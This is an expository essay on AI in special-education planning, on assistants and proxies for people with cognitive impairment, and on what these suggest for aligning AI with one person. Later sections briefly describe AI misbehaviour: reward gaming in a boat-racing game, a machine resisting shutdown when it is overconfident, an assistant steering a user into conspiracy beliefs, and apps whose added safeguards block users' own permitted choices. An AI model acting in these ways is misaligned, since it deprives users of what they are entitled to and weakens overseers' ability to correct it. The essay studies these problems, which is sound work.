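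Illinois is less strict. In a letter to administrators, the state's director of special education asked districts to review their AI policies to prevent violations of the rights of students with IEPs (Douglas, 2026). The letter does not forbid AI or require schools to tell parents about its use.

Georgia's advice is clearer, but because so many teachers already use AI, it may mainly encourage them to keep quiet about it. Coleman and Waterfield propose that educators tell the family and the rest of the team when they have used AI, mark the text it produced and keep a record of their edits. This seems more useful than a ban. If parents can see that the teacher never changed an AI-written goal, they have a good reason to ask why it suits their child. Schools would also have to train their staff, since only 22 percent of the teachers in CDT's survey had received training or guidance on AI's risks.

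### When the draft is ready before the family

Teachers brought finished plans to meetings long before AI, but AI could make these drafts easier or harder to change. A teacher who has spent six hours on a plan may resist starting again, while one who has spent ten minutes drafting it with AI could write a new version with Leo's father in the room. But the father may find it harder to object to several pages of confident prose than to rough notes.

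Based on the experiments, new teachers who use AI will probably write better-worded goals in less time. The experiments don't show what happens when a parent disagrees with the draft. Research on coaching suggests that children gain more from what teachers do after the meeting than from better wording. The time saved may therefore matter more than the improved goals, if teachers can spend it watching recess, checking progress or talking to parents. But a school could just as easily use that time to give each teacher more plans to write.

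The effect probably depends largely on when the teacher uses AI. If she first asks Leo's father what he wants and watches Leo at recess, the draft can start from what she learned. If she begins with Leo's diagnosis and last year's plan, his father has to persuade her to change something that already looks complete. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning teams to draft with AI before or after they hear from the parents. They could then count how many of the parents' concerns became goals or services, as Kurth and colleagues did.

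Parents who bring clear questions should make it harder for a draft to pass without discussion. But if both sides let AI do most of the writing, they may exchange longer documents without learning anything new about the child. Ruby's school could produce a persuasive case for three lessons, and her mother could produce an equally persuasive case for five. Neither would mention that the lessons clash with art unless someone had asked Ruby.

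## How do AI assistants and AI proxies now serve people with cognitive impairment?

Teachers and parents use AI to write about a disabled child. Other AI systems serve the disabled person directly. Assistants answer questions and give reminders, and AI proxies predict or state the wishes of a person who cannot state them. Most research on these systems concerns older adults with memory loss, and the studies are small. They are still useful for thinking about children like Tess, because many people with early dementia can say what they think of a helper that others chose for them.

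### Protection that gets in the way

A 60-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment wanted to change the time of a reminder in his app, but the app would not accept the change until a second person confirmed it by face recognition. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how he and 44 other people with cognitive impairment used AI. The researchers interviewed 31 of the 45, including all 22 with mild impairment. For the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or relative instead.

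The participants used apps that answered health questions, gave reminders, ran memory exercises or kept them company. Many features were meant to protect users, such as refusing to give a diagnosis, sending health data to relatives or cutting off long conversations. Doctors and relatives generally liked these features, but almost everyone with mild impairment described some conflict with them. A 67-year-old man was tired of needing his family's approval for things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A 66-year-old woman complained that tasks she used to do alone now took many steps and involved other people.

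Other features helped people think for themselves. When a 72-year-old man could not find his medicine, his app prompted him to think about whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. Even this kind of help could be tiring, and he sometimes wanted a plain answer instead of another series of questions.

The accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no complaints. They may no longer have been able to notice a restriction or object to it. One relative said of a woman in her care, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues also offer other explanations. People with severe impairment used AI less often and for simpler purposes, and their carers often pressed the buttons for them. Some people may also have come to want less. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said such limited information would once have made him angry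 but now suited him.

The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers spoke to each person or carer only once and did not follow anyone as their condition worsened. The researchers also set aside carers' claims about how the person felt, which was a sensible precaution but leaves no evidence about whether the people with severe impairment minded.

A company that judged its app by the number of complaints or by carers' satisfaction could therefore conclude that strict controls work best for the people least able to object. Meng and colleagues suggest also counting how often users start a conversation or dispute the AI's suggestions. These counts would be informative for people with mild impairment, but a low count for someone with severe impairment could again mean either contentment or an inability to object.

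### Whom the helper should obey

Relatives and users also disagree about who should be in charge of such a system. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards about a household "bot" to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and similar ones to nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and the relative or other carer who supported them. In one storyboard, a man who has wandered off in the past heads for the front door while his wife is shopping, and the bot locks it and messages her. In another, a woman tells her son that her bad driving last week was a one-time mistake, and the bot mentions two more incidents.

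The healthy adults wanted a bot that stayed in the background and did what they told it. Many were reluctant to have one at all, and some worried that accepting this kind of help would bring on the decline it was meant to help with. People with memory problems wanted it to do more. Several hoped it would speak up for them when they no longer could, and a 70-year-old woman wanted to include it in her legal papers. Carers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened.

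These wishes conflict. If a carer can overrule the bot, it is a weak advocate in the disputes where the person needs one. IDEA has a similar gap, since a child whose parent is available gets no separate representative. Some participants also wanted the bot to keep secrets. One woman with memory problems feared her children would ask it about her driving.

Timing is another obstacle. To be a good advocate, the bot would need years of contact with the person, but healthy people didn't want one yet. Chang and colleagues suggest starting much earlier with ordinary tasks, such as managing a busy family's schedule. This might work, but using a bot to manage a calendar at 40 doesn't mean a person has agreed to let it represent them at 80.

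Nobody in the study used a real bot, so participants could only describe how they imagined one. The researchers also interviewed each person with memory problems together with their carer, which may have made it awkward for the person to say they wanted protection from that carer. Only one of the nine reported a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment.

### What parents know, and what they miss

The person who best knows an adult with intellectual disabilities is often a parent who will not always be there. In *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 parents from 13 families whose adult children were preparing for semi-independent living. They asked how the parents helped with daily life and what they would want from technology.

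Parents typically prompted their son or daughter to start a task, helped with the difficult steps and checked the result. One parent marked the washing machine so that a son who might not be able to read "hot" and "cold" could set the temperature. Parents tried to do less as a skill improved. Most existing apps keep giving the same prompts until someone changes the settings. One mother wanted AI to detect when her son had learned a step, stop prompting him and move on to something harder. This resembles the progress-monitoring rule that teachers must raise a goal once a student has outgrown it.

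Much of what parents know gets lost when someone else takes over. The same mother told a new support worker that her son was left-handed, and by her account the worker took six months to realize it. Another parent said her daughter would sit and wait for somebody to notice she needed something. Tyshka and colleagues therefore propose that a system start learning a person's routines and signs of difficulty while the parents are still there to explain them.

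A system that learned from parents would also learn their mistakes. One parent did not know that their son could cook a pizza in the oven until he did it, and a device set up on that parent's advice might have kept him away from the oven. The researchers did not interview the sons and daughters, so they could not check the parents' views against their children's. Many parents wanted to keep technology out of bedrooms and bathrooms, but their children might have chosen different limits. The researchers recruited most of the families through an organization that develops this kind of housing, so these families were probably better placed than others to plan a move.

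### When software finishes the sentence

Suppose Tess replaces her picture board with a speech device that uses a language model, and presses "laundry" and "no". The device might say, "No, I don't want to go to the laundry." Or it might say, "I don't like the laundry because it's too loud." The second sentence would be more useful to her team, but Tess didn't give a reason.

Devices like this exist because composing a message can be very slow. In 2022, Junxiao Shen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge described KWickChat, which suggests whole sentences based on a few keywords, the conversation so far and some facts about the user. In 2024, Google researchers reported on SpeakFaster, in which a user types little more than the first letter of each word. Two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis, wrote 29 to 60 percent faster with it than with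 their usual eye-typing method.

A person is still the author of a message that AI helped write if they know what they want to say, can read the suggestions and can reject a wrong one, much like an executive who signs a letter that an assistant drafted. In 2023, Stephanie Valencia and colleagues had 12 users of speech devices try AI-written phrases. The users expected to save time and effort but wanted the phrases to sound like them.

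AI suggestions can also change what people say, even people who write easily. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Those who had an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

Tess has much less protection. She may not be able to read the suggestions, and she may accept the first sentence because it ends the conversation. Her device has no information about what she has seen, so it would pass the picture test used for facilitated communication. But that test would not detect a reason or feeling that the software added to a longer message.

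Her teacher could find those additions by deleting one fact from the device's settings, such as a note that Tess dislikes noise, and pressing the same two buttons again. If "because it's too loud" disappeared, the reason had come from whoever wrote the note. The note might still be correct, so the teacher could use pictures to ask Tess about the noise. At a meeting, the device should speak the words she pressed before the full sentence, so the team can hear how much the software has added.

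### Training a stand-in for the end of life

Unlike a speech device, an AI proxy for medical decisions has to answer even when the person has given no input. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, practice training such a proxy. The participants chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer.

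They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided in each whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. After recording each choice, they saw the recommendation and reasoning of the AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They said whether they agreed and could correct it before the next scenario. They agreed with 65 of its 75 recommendations (86.7 percent).

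In nine of those 65 cases, however, the participant had first chosen the opposite. The table compares the published figure with two others calculated from the participants' individual choices.

| What is counted | Cases out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant agreed after reading the AI's reasons | 65 | 86.7% |
| The AI's recommendation matched the participant's first choice | 56 | 74.7% |
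| The most common choice in each scenario matched the participant's first choice | 53 | 70.7% |

The last row is a rule that gives everyone the majority's answer. This rule has the benefit of hindsight, since nobody knew the majority's answers beforehand. Although each participant had described their values to the AI, it did only slightly better than the rule. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o.

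In the nine changes of mind, the AI's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, as a good conversation with a doctor can, or may have persuaded them against it. A participant can reconsider the next day and change back, but a patient in a coma cannot, and the AI would give equally persuasive reasons for a wrong recommendation.

Agreement among these 15 people is poor evidence of accuracy for patients who can't answer, because the participants could correct the AI after each scenario and were imagining illnesses that most of them did not have. Some people want something different once they are ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of studies that found about 30 percent of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict. People who have never been able to describe their values could not complete the first step of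 the training.

The best argument for such a system is that some people have nobody they trust to decide for them. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone, so their alternative to an AI might be a stranger. However, not all participants wanted the AI to decide. Sim and colleagues sorted the participants' ideas into four roles. The AI could draw out a person's values, teach people about hard choices, defend their recorded wishes in a family dispute, or decide with a human's approval. The first two roles avoid most of the problem because the person can still disagree.

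### Predicting a choice from someone's own words

Many patients will never have trained a proxy. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a large survey to predict these patients' choices instead. A program would predict that a patient would want what people of a similar age, gender and background said they would want. Critics objected that even a correct prediction made this way would not be based on the patient's own reasons.

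Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing a version that learns from the individual. Developers would fine-tune (further train) an existing language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment that the patient gave while well. They could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more times.

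The paper's main example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might suggest that most young women would not want this, while a model trained on S's own writing might predict that she would. The model would also estimate how sure she would be and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

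The team had not finished its prototype by April 2026, according to its reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The closest test so far is by a group that includes Starke and Jox, who had earlier doubted the proposal would work. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used information that medical records usually contain, and the third added details about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6 percent accurate.

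That is a real improvement on the partners, but the models learned from survey answers, not from anyone's emails, so the central idea of the 2024 proposal is still untested. The 70.6 percent, like the surrogates' predictions about stroke treatment, is hard to judge without knowing how often guessing the most common answer would be right.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study outside medicine in which a language model used interviews with people to predict their attitudes and values. The model matched people's answers about 85 percent as well as they matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. This makes a personal predictor more plausible, but the people in the study had answered an interviewer's questions at length, while a patient's old emails may contain nothing about illness or death.

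*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the personalized predictor ("P4") is unnecessary where there is good evidence of a patient's wishes and unhelpful where there isn't. The first claim overlooks cases like that of S, whose husband and parents had years of evidence about her and still disagreed, so a third interpretation of that evidence might be useful. The second claim is harder to answer. If S had never written about anything relevant, the model would have to rely on what it had learned from other people, and her family might mistake the result for her own view.

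Nobody can check the prediction with the patient it is for, so Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on people who can still answer, as researchers already do with human surrogates. Even a patient who recovers may want something different because of the illness. Surrogates face the same problem, but a husband at the bedside can see his wife pull at a tube or calm down when music plays. A model trained only on her old writing lacks this information.

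The proposal also assumes that the patient was once able to decide. For Tess, as for Joseph Saikewicz, there may be no fact about what she would have chosen, and more data would not supply one. A model trained on her button presses might predict which activity she will pick tomorrow. That would help her teachers, but a doctor could not use it to determine whether she would accept chemotherapy.

### What a model assumes when it knows little

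Language models' advice on these decisions reflects assumptions built into the models. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study of models giving clinical advice, found that models differed in which values their advice favored by default and in how much the advice changed when a patient stated a preference. Two patients who said the same thing could therefore get different advice if their hospitals had bought different software. The study used only English prompts and American medical norms.

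By default, AI models may portray people with intellectual disabilities as less capable than they are. Researchers at Special Olympics International and Oregon State University had five popular models write about 25,000 stories about everyday situations, such as crossing a street, shopping or working. Half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* reports that the characters with intellectual disabilities were supervised more, had less autonomy and took less part in decisions. The models also tended to make them younger, even when the request gave no age.

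The researchers used another AI to judge the stories, and it may have been biased too. Some of the difference in supervision reflects real life, since many people with intellectual disabilities do have more help than others. But that doesn't explain why the characters were younger, or justify assuming that a particular woman needs someone with her when she goes to the store.

The study measured fiction, so we can only infer that the same assumptions affect assistants and speech devices. The risk is probably greatest when a system has little other information. Given "laundry" and "no", Tess's device might produce "Can someone help me? I don't want to go," adding a request for help that she never made.

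## Which parts of the process carry over to aligning AI with one person?

Tess's speech device has to infer what else she means from only "laundry" and "no". Every AI system that serves one person has a version of this problem. Some AI researchers treat the person's unstated wishes as something a machine can learn by watching them. Others treat the machine's instructions as a contract with gaps that someone must fill later. An IEP team does both, since it gathers evidence about a child and writes an agreement it expects to revise.

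### A machine that does not know the goal

In an assistance game, a person and a machine work toward the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends partly on θ, a quantity that represents what the person wants and that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

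Sharing a reward gives the machine a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The machine sees her choice, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.52 to her and a paperclip 0.48. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples. The machine then makes 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth about 47.8 (92 × 0.52). But if she makes one of each, and the machine infers that she values both about equally, they end up with 51 of each, worth 51 in total. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains about 3.2 overall.

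Early assistance games were small, often with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant had to help build a house without seeing the design. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 percent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

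In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, these methods achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the value of the best joint strategy. They proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

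These results all assume a person who knows something the machine needs to learn. The Minecraft players could see the finished house. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the human knows the objective. But Leo may not know yet whether he wants company at recess, and nobody can show him a picture of the life he would like best.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its model, the person learns what they like by trying things. The machine chooses what the person gets, and it can observe their requests but not how much they enjoy the results. If it always provides the option requested most, both can get stuck on a worse one. Tess might have a pleasant first day in a mailroom, keep asking for it and never find out that she prefers a greenhouse. A better assistant makes sure she tries each option often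 enough before it relies on her requests.

Chan and colleagues also found that someone who chooses badly alone can be easier to help than someone who chooses well. Suppose every activity gives Tess either a good day or a bad one. After a good day she asks for the same activity again, and after a bad day she asks for a different one. On her own, she would abandon her favorite activity every time it went badly. But an assistant can infer from her requests exactly how each day went, so together they can do as well as an ideal learner who experienced every day directly. Real people are less consistent, but the result suggests that a clear way to show "more" or "stop" may help Tess more than training in how to make sensible choices.

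The machine also needs a reasonable model of how the person behaves. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a very small error in this model can badly distort the wishes a machine infers. In its experiments, however, the machine consistently inferred wishes more accurately as its model of the person improved.

Bad assumptions about a person can also affect whether a machine obeys them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is at least somewhat rational. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), that reason weakens when the machine is confident about what the person wants and treats them as irrational. This is a particular danger for people with intellectual disabilities, because language models tend to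 portray them as less capable than they are. It would be safer for the system to follow Tess's "stop" as a fixed rule, however it rates her reasoning.

### Instructions as a contract with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's reward function, which scores its behavior, to a contract. People who write contracts cannot foresee everything, and some terms cost too much to write or are impossible for a court to check. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

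People sometimes leave gaps on purpose, perhaps because they plan to renegotiate when they know more or expect a third party with better information to settle the question later. Congress did something similar when it left "appropriate" undefined and provided for yearly reviews and hearings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI designers should also plan for gaps, since gaps are unavoidable.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room to show how people fill gaps in a contract. If a vase is in the way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She infers the missing term from law, custom and her conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. They conclude that an AI system must be able to consult the norms around it as well as its instructions.

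Shared norms are most useful where nearly everyone would fill the gap in the same way. Tess's assistant can infer from them that it shouldn't break a vase or read her messages aloud on the bus, but not whether she minds the noise of the dryers. An IEP mostly deals with gaps like the last one, where the answer depends on the person, so the contract theory explains why the plan needs revising but not how to find out what to put in it.

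The process does offer a useful warning about measurable goals. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is not, so paying a teacher a fixed salary can be better than paying by test scores. Suppose an AI coach helps Leo at recess. If its developers train it to maximize how often he approaches other children, it may learn to nag him. They could still record the number and show it to his father without using it as a reward. A school would find it harder to separate the evidence from the target, because the count in Leo's plan serves as both.

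People's requests also depend on what they think the machine can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, describe someone who asks a robot for tea and suggests using a ladder to reach the leaves on a high shelf. The robot can't climb a ladder, but the suggestion shows that the person wants the good leaves, not the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. Asking "Is that all you need?" would not have revealed this, because the person doesn't realize anything is missing. Parents at an IEP meeting probably leave things out for the same reason. If Ruby's mother believes the district has no phonics teacher, she may ask for extra worksheets, and a good team would ask what she hopes the worksheets will achieve.

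The contract comparison is still fairly undeveloped for current AI. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models but says its specific implications for them are underexplored.

### When the evidence comes from other people

In the basic assistance game, the machine learns from the person it serves, but an assistant for Tess would learn much of what it knows from her mother and teachers. They can be wrong, and they have wishes of their own. Her mother, for example, might prefer the placement that lets her get to work on time. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a machine that serves several people with different interests in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, and warned that some may misrepresent what they want. An assistant for Tess should therefore treat her mother's report as evidence about Tess, and record her mother's own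 needs separately.

A less obvious danger is counting the same opinion twice. Suppose the assistant must choose between a greenhouse (A) and a mailroom (B) for Tess's Thursday, and at first each is equally likely to be the one she prefers. Her mother says B, and sources like her are right 68 percent of the time, the average for relatives in the medical studies. Staff have let Tess try both places, and her behavior points to A. The example assumes that this kind of observation is right 80 percent of the time, an invented figure, and that each source is equally accurate whichever place Tess prefers.

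To combine the evidence, the assistant starts with odds of 1 to 1 that Tess prefers A over B. For each piece of evidence, it multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence would be if Tess preferred A, divided by how likely it would be if she preferred B. Her mother would say B 32 percent of the time if Tess preferred A and 68 percent of the time if she preferred B, so her mother's opinion multiplies the odds by 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47.

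| Evidence so far | Odds of A against B | Chance that Tess prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Mother says B | 1 × 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 | 32% |
| Observation points to A | 0.47 × 0.80/0.20 = 1.88 | 65% |
| Teacher also says B, judging independently | 1.88 × 0.32/0.68 = 0.89 | 47% |
| Teacher also says B, but only repeats the mother | 1.88 × 1 = 1.88 | 65% |

The last two rows are alternatives. If the teacher has formed her own view and is as accurate as the mother, her answer adds enough evidence that the assistant should choose the mailroom. If she is only repeating what the mother told her, she would have said the mailroom whatever Tess preferred, so her answer adds no evidence and the assistant should still choose the greenhouse.

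If the teacher repeats the mother's opinion even one time in ten and otherwise judges for herself, the chance of A is about 51 percent, so the greenhouse is just ahead again. If she repeats it half the time, the chance is about 60 percent. The assistant therefore needs to know how the teacher formed her opinion as well as what it is. This is hard to find out in an IEP meeting, because everyone hears everyone else. Asking each person separately beforehand would help.

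People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. The mother and teacher may both have seen Tess only in noisy rooms or read the same old report. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives an example in which one source serves as a backup for another and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. Both are wrong in 4 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20 percent if they always err together.

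Adding more AI models to the discussion may not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a group of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

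The average correlation between the nine models' errors, φ, was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Giving better models more weight barely helped.

A model may also accept a proxy's mistake too readily. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a wrong source influences a model most when the source's errors resemble the model's own. If Tess's teacher and the model both underestimate her, each estimate will seem to confirm the other.

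The calculation in the table is only as reliable as its accuracy figures. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, note that when sources conflict because the machine has misjudged at least one of them, it should become less certain instead of simply multiplying the probabilities. For Tess, that would mean treating the 65 percent as a reason to try the greenhouse first and keep watching. A second, independent observation that also pointed to A would raise the chance to about 88 percent.

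The observations should also vary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that combining sources with different blind spots narrows the range of wishes that fit the evidence. Most sources seem to be ambiguous in similar ways, however, and the paper suggests gathering data in more than one environment. If staff always take Tess to the greenhouse with her favorite aide, they cannot tell from ten visits whether she likes the plants or the aide. They would learn more from one visit with someone else than from five more with the same aide.

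### Six devices and their AI versions

Schools have used the devices in the table below for fifty years, but the AI versions have no comparable record. The claims here about how those versions would work are inferences from the school evidence and the theories above.

| Device | What it does in schools | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Written baseline | Shows what the child could do before the plan began | A dated record of what the person did and chose before the system arrived, with the source of each entry |
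| Direct evidence from the person | Corrects proxies' mistakes | Repeated choices among real options, with notes on the conditions |
| Scheduled revision | Makes the team reconsider a plan that isn't working | A rule that forces a change after repeated refusals, and a date for people to reconsider the goal |
| Stay-put rule | Stops the school from imposing a change during a dispute | Access to the old version and settings while someone objects |
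| Burden of proof | Decides who loses when the evidence is even | A duty on whoever wants to restrict the person to justify it |
| Outside review | Gives the family evidence that the school doesn't control | An independent person who inspects the logs and meets the user |

Direct evidence is the part of the process most worth copying. An assistant could offer Tess choices at different times of day, switch the sides on which pictures appear and track the results for months, which few teachers have time to do. It could also record her responses separately from its interpretation of them. But whoever designs the system decides which choices she sees, and offering a choice can change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people's stated preferences depend on the wording of the question and whether they have to choose, rate or price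 the options. A person with Tess's vocabulary has little chance to object to the wording, so a human should regularly check the choices the assistant offers.

A written baseline would be easy to make and could show whether Tess changed after the system arrived. But the system might treat the baseline as its goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a man's preferences as they were at the start. If he began with unhealthy ways of thinking, it might keep encouraging them even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Repeating the same school goal every year has a similar effect. Tess's baseline should therefore be used only for comparison, and she should be free to outgrow it.

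Scheduled revision needs one timetable for small changes and another for major ones. An assistant can change how it presents an activity within minutes, and should do so if the change is harmless and easy to undo. A decision to give up on finding Tess a job should wait for people who know her and for evidence collected over weeks. Weekly checks of reading scores already produce false alarms, and a system that checked every hour would produce many more.

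The stay-put rule could protect Tess from an update that removed words from her speech device or made its sentences longer. The company would have to keep the old version running until someone resolved the objection, except in urgent security cases. That would cost money, but losing familiar words could leave her unable to object to anything else. But the rule must not keep her in an activity she is refusing. For Ruby, it preserves lessons her mother wants to keep, whereas Tess's refusal of the laundry should take effect at once.

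The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is close, as it is at 47 percent. Justice Ginsburg argued that the side with better access to the evidence should bear that burden. Her argument is even stronger for an AI company, which holds the logs, the model and its own test results. If the company or a relative wants the assistant to block something Tess keeps choosing, they should have to show why. This rule would also have helped the man who needed a second person's face to change his own reminder.

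Outside review is the hardest part of the process to reproduce. An independent evaluation helps Ruby's mother because the examiner tests Ruby and doesn't work for the district. A second AI model that reads the first one's summary offers neither advantage, and Kohli's results suggest it may miss the same errors. A human reviewer who had access to the logs and spent time with the user would be better. Reviewing every user's case this way would be expensive, so a regulator could choose a random sample. Random selection would also reach people who never complain.

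### Where the comparison breaks down

IDEA's procedures assume that the school has interests of its own, as an AI company does, so the law is a better model for AI than it might seem. But a district can save money by giving Ruby fewer lessons, while an AI company may earn more if Tess uses its product longer or buys what it recommends. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites an AI shopping service that takes a 20 percent commission and Amazon's claim that its assistant would add $10 billion in sales in a single year. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that a company can give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. The rules for schools mostly guard against too little service, so an AI version would also have to guard against companies pushing more use or purchases than the user needs.

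When a teacher misunderstands Tess, the mistake affects one student, and next year's teacher may notice it. A flawed update to an AI assistant can reach every user on the same day, and all of their assistants may then be wrong in the same way. If the company finds the flaw, it can correct them all just as quickly. State complaints are a better model than hearings for handling such flaws, because the state must consider other children who may have the same problem.

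An assistant also acts much faster than a school, and could make thousands of small decisions for Tess before a yearly review. If a dispute over an assistant took as long as Amy Rowley's court case, the product would no longer exist by the time the dispute was decided.

The greatest difference may be how continuously an AI system can influence what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first step −100 because he doesn't want to become one, but once he has changed, he rates each further step +100. Over three steps his ratings total +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. The more obvious alternative is to judge every step by his original wishes, but that leads back to lock-in. The researchers compared eight definitions of alignment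 and found that every one either permitted influence people would not want or made the system too cautious to be useful.

Schools have never solved this problem either, but Tess goes home in the afternoon and sometimes gets a new teacher, while an assistant in her speech device might be with her whenever she speaks. Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment should therefore mean controlling how a system changes people's preferences over time. A modest first step would be to compare what Tess chooses with the assistant to what she chooses without it, on her old picture board. A growing gap would be a reason to investigate, though it would not show which choices were better.

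Finally, many of these users can't complain on their own behalf. IDEA partly solves this by giving parents the right to act for the child, but an adult who buys an assistant may have no one in that role.

### Following a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI should not aim at a person's preferences, because preferences are often incomplete, change over time and adapt to bad circumstances. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It leaves hard choices to the person, respects the values behind a request, lets those values change without manipulating them and takes other people into account.

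They also point out that much AI training already works this way. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether each answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would like to receive it themselves.

For Tess, a role standard would settle some questions that her preferences can't. A speech device should not invent reasons for her, even if her parents like the longer sentences and she doesn't notice them. But a rule to respect her values doesn't specify what they are. Much like "appropriate education," "good assistant" sets useful limits, but someone still has to find out what this particular person needs.

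Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that participation in negotiating the standards can increase inequality, because some groups have better means of making themselves heard. The school record supports this concern, since families in rich districts use mediation much more than families in poor ones. People like Tess would probably be left out of the negotiation unless someone designed a way for them to take part.

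### Making the AI a fiduciary

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, is legally required to act for another person's benefit. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) suggests using this duty to fill gaps in an AI's instructions. In Nay's example, a woman asks an AI adviser to maximize her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. When she instead asks for the best chance of a comfortable minimum, it buys assets that look valuable but that she can't sell when she needs cash. Telling it to also act as her fiduciary would rule out many such mistakes without her having to list them.

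Nay tested whether models understood the duty by having them predict how courts had judged people's conduct. OpenAI's newest model at the time predicted 78 percent of the judgments correctly, compared with 27 percent for one from 2020. Those models are long out of date. A system can also recognize disloyalty in a court opinion and still be disloyal itself, particularly if its maker profits from the disloyalty.

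A fiduciary duty may do more good if it falls on the company. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes barring developers from letting their interest in engagement or revenue override users' welfare. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that chatbots currently owe their users no fiduciary duty, and that a fiduciary would have to disclose a conflict of interest, remove it or refuse the work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the duty of loyalty as a response to the old worry that agents will exploit their position.

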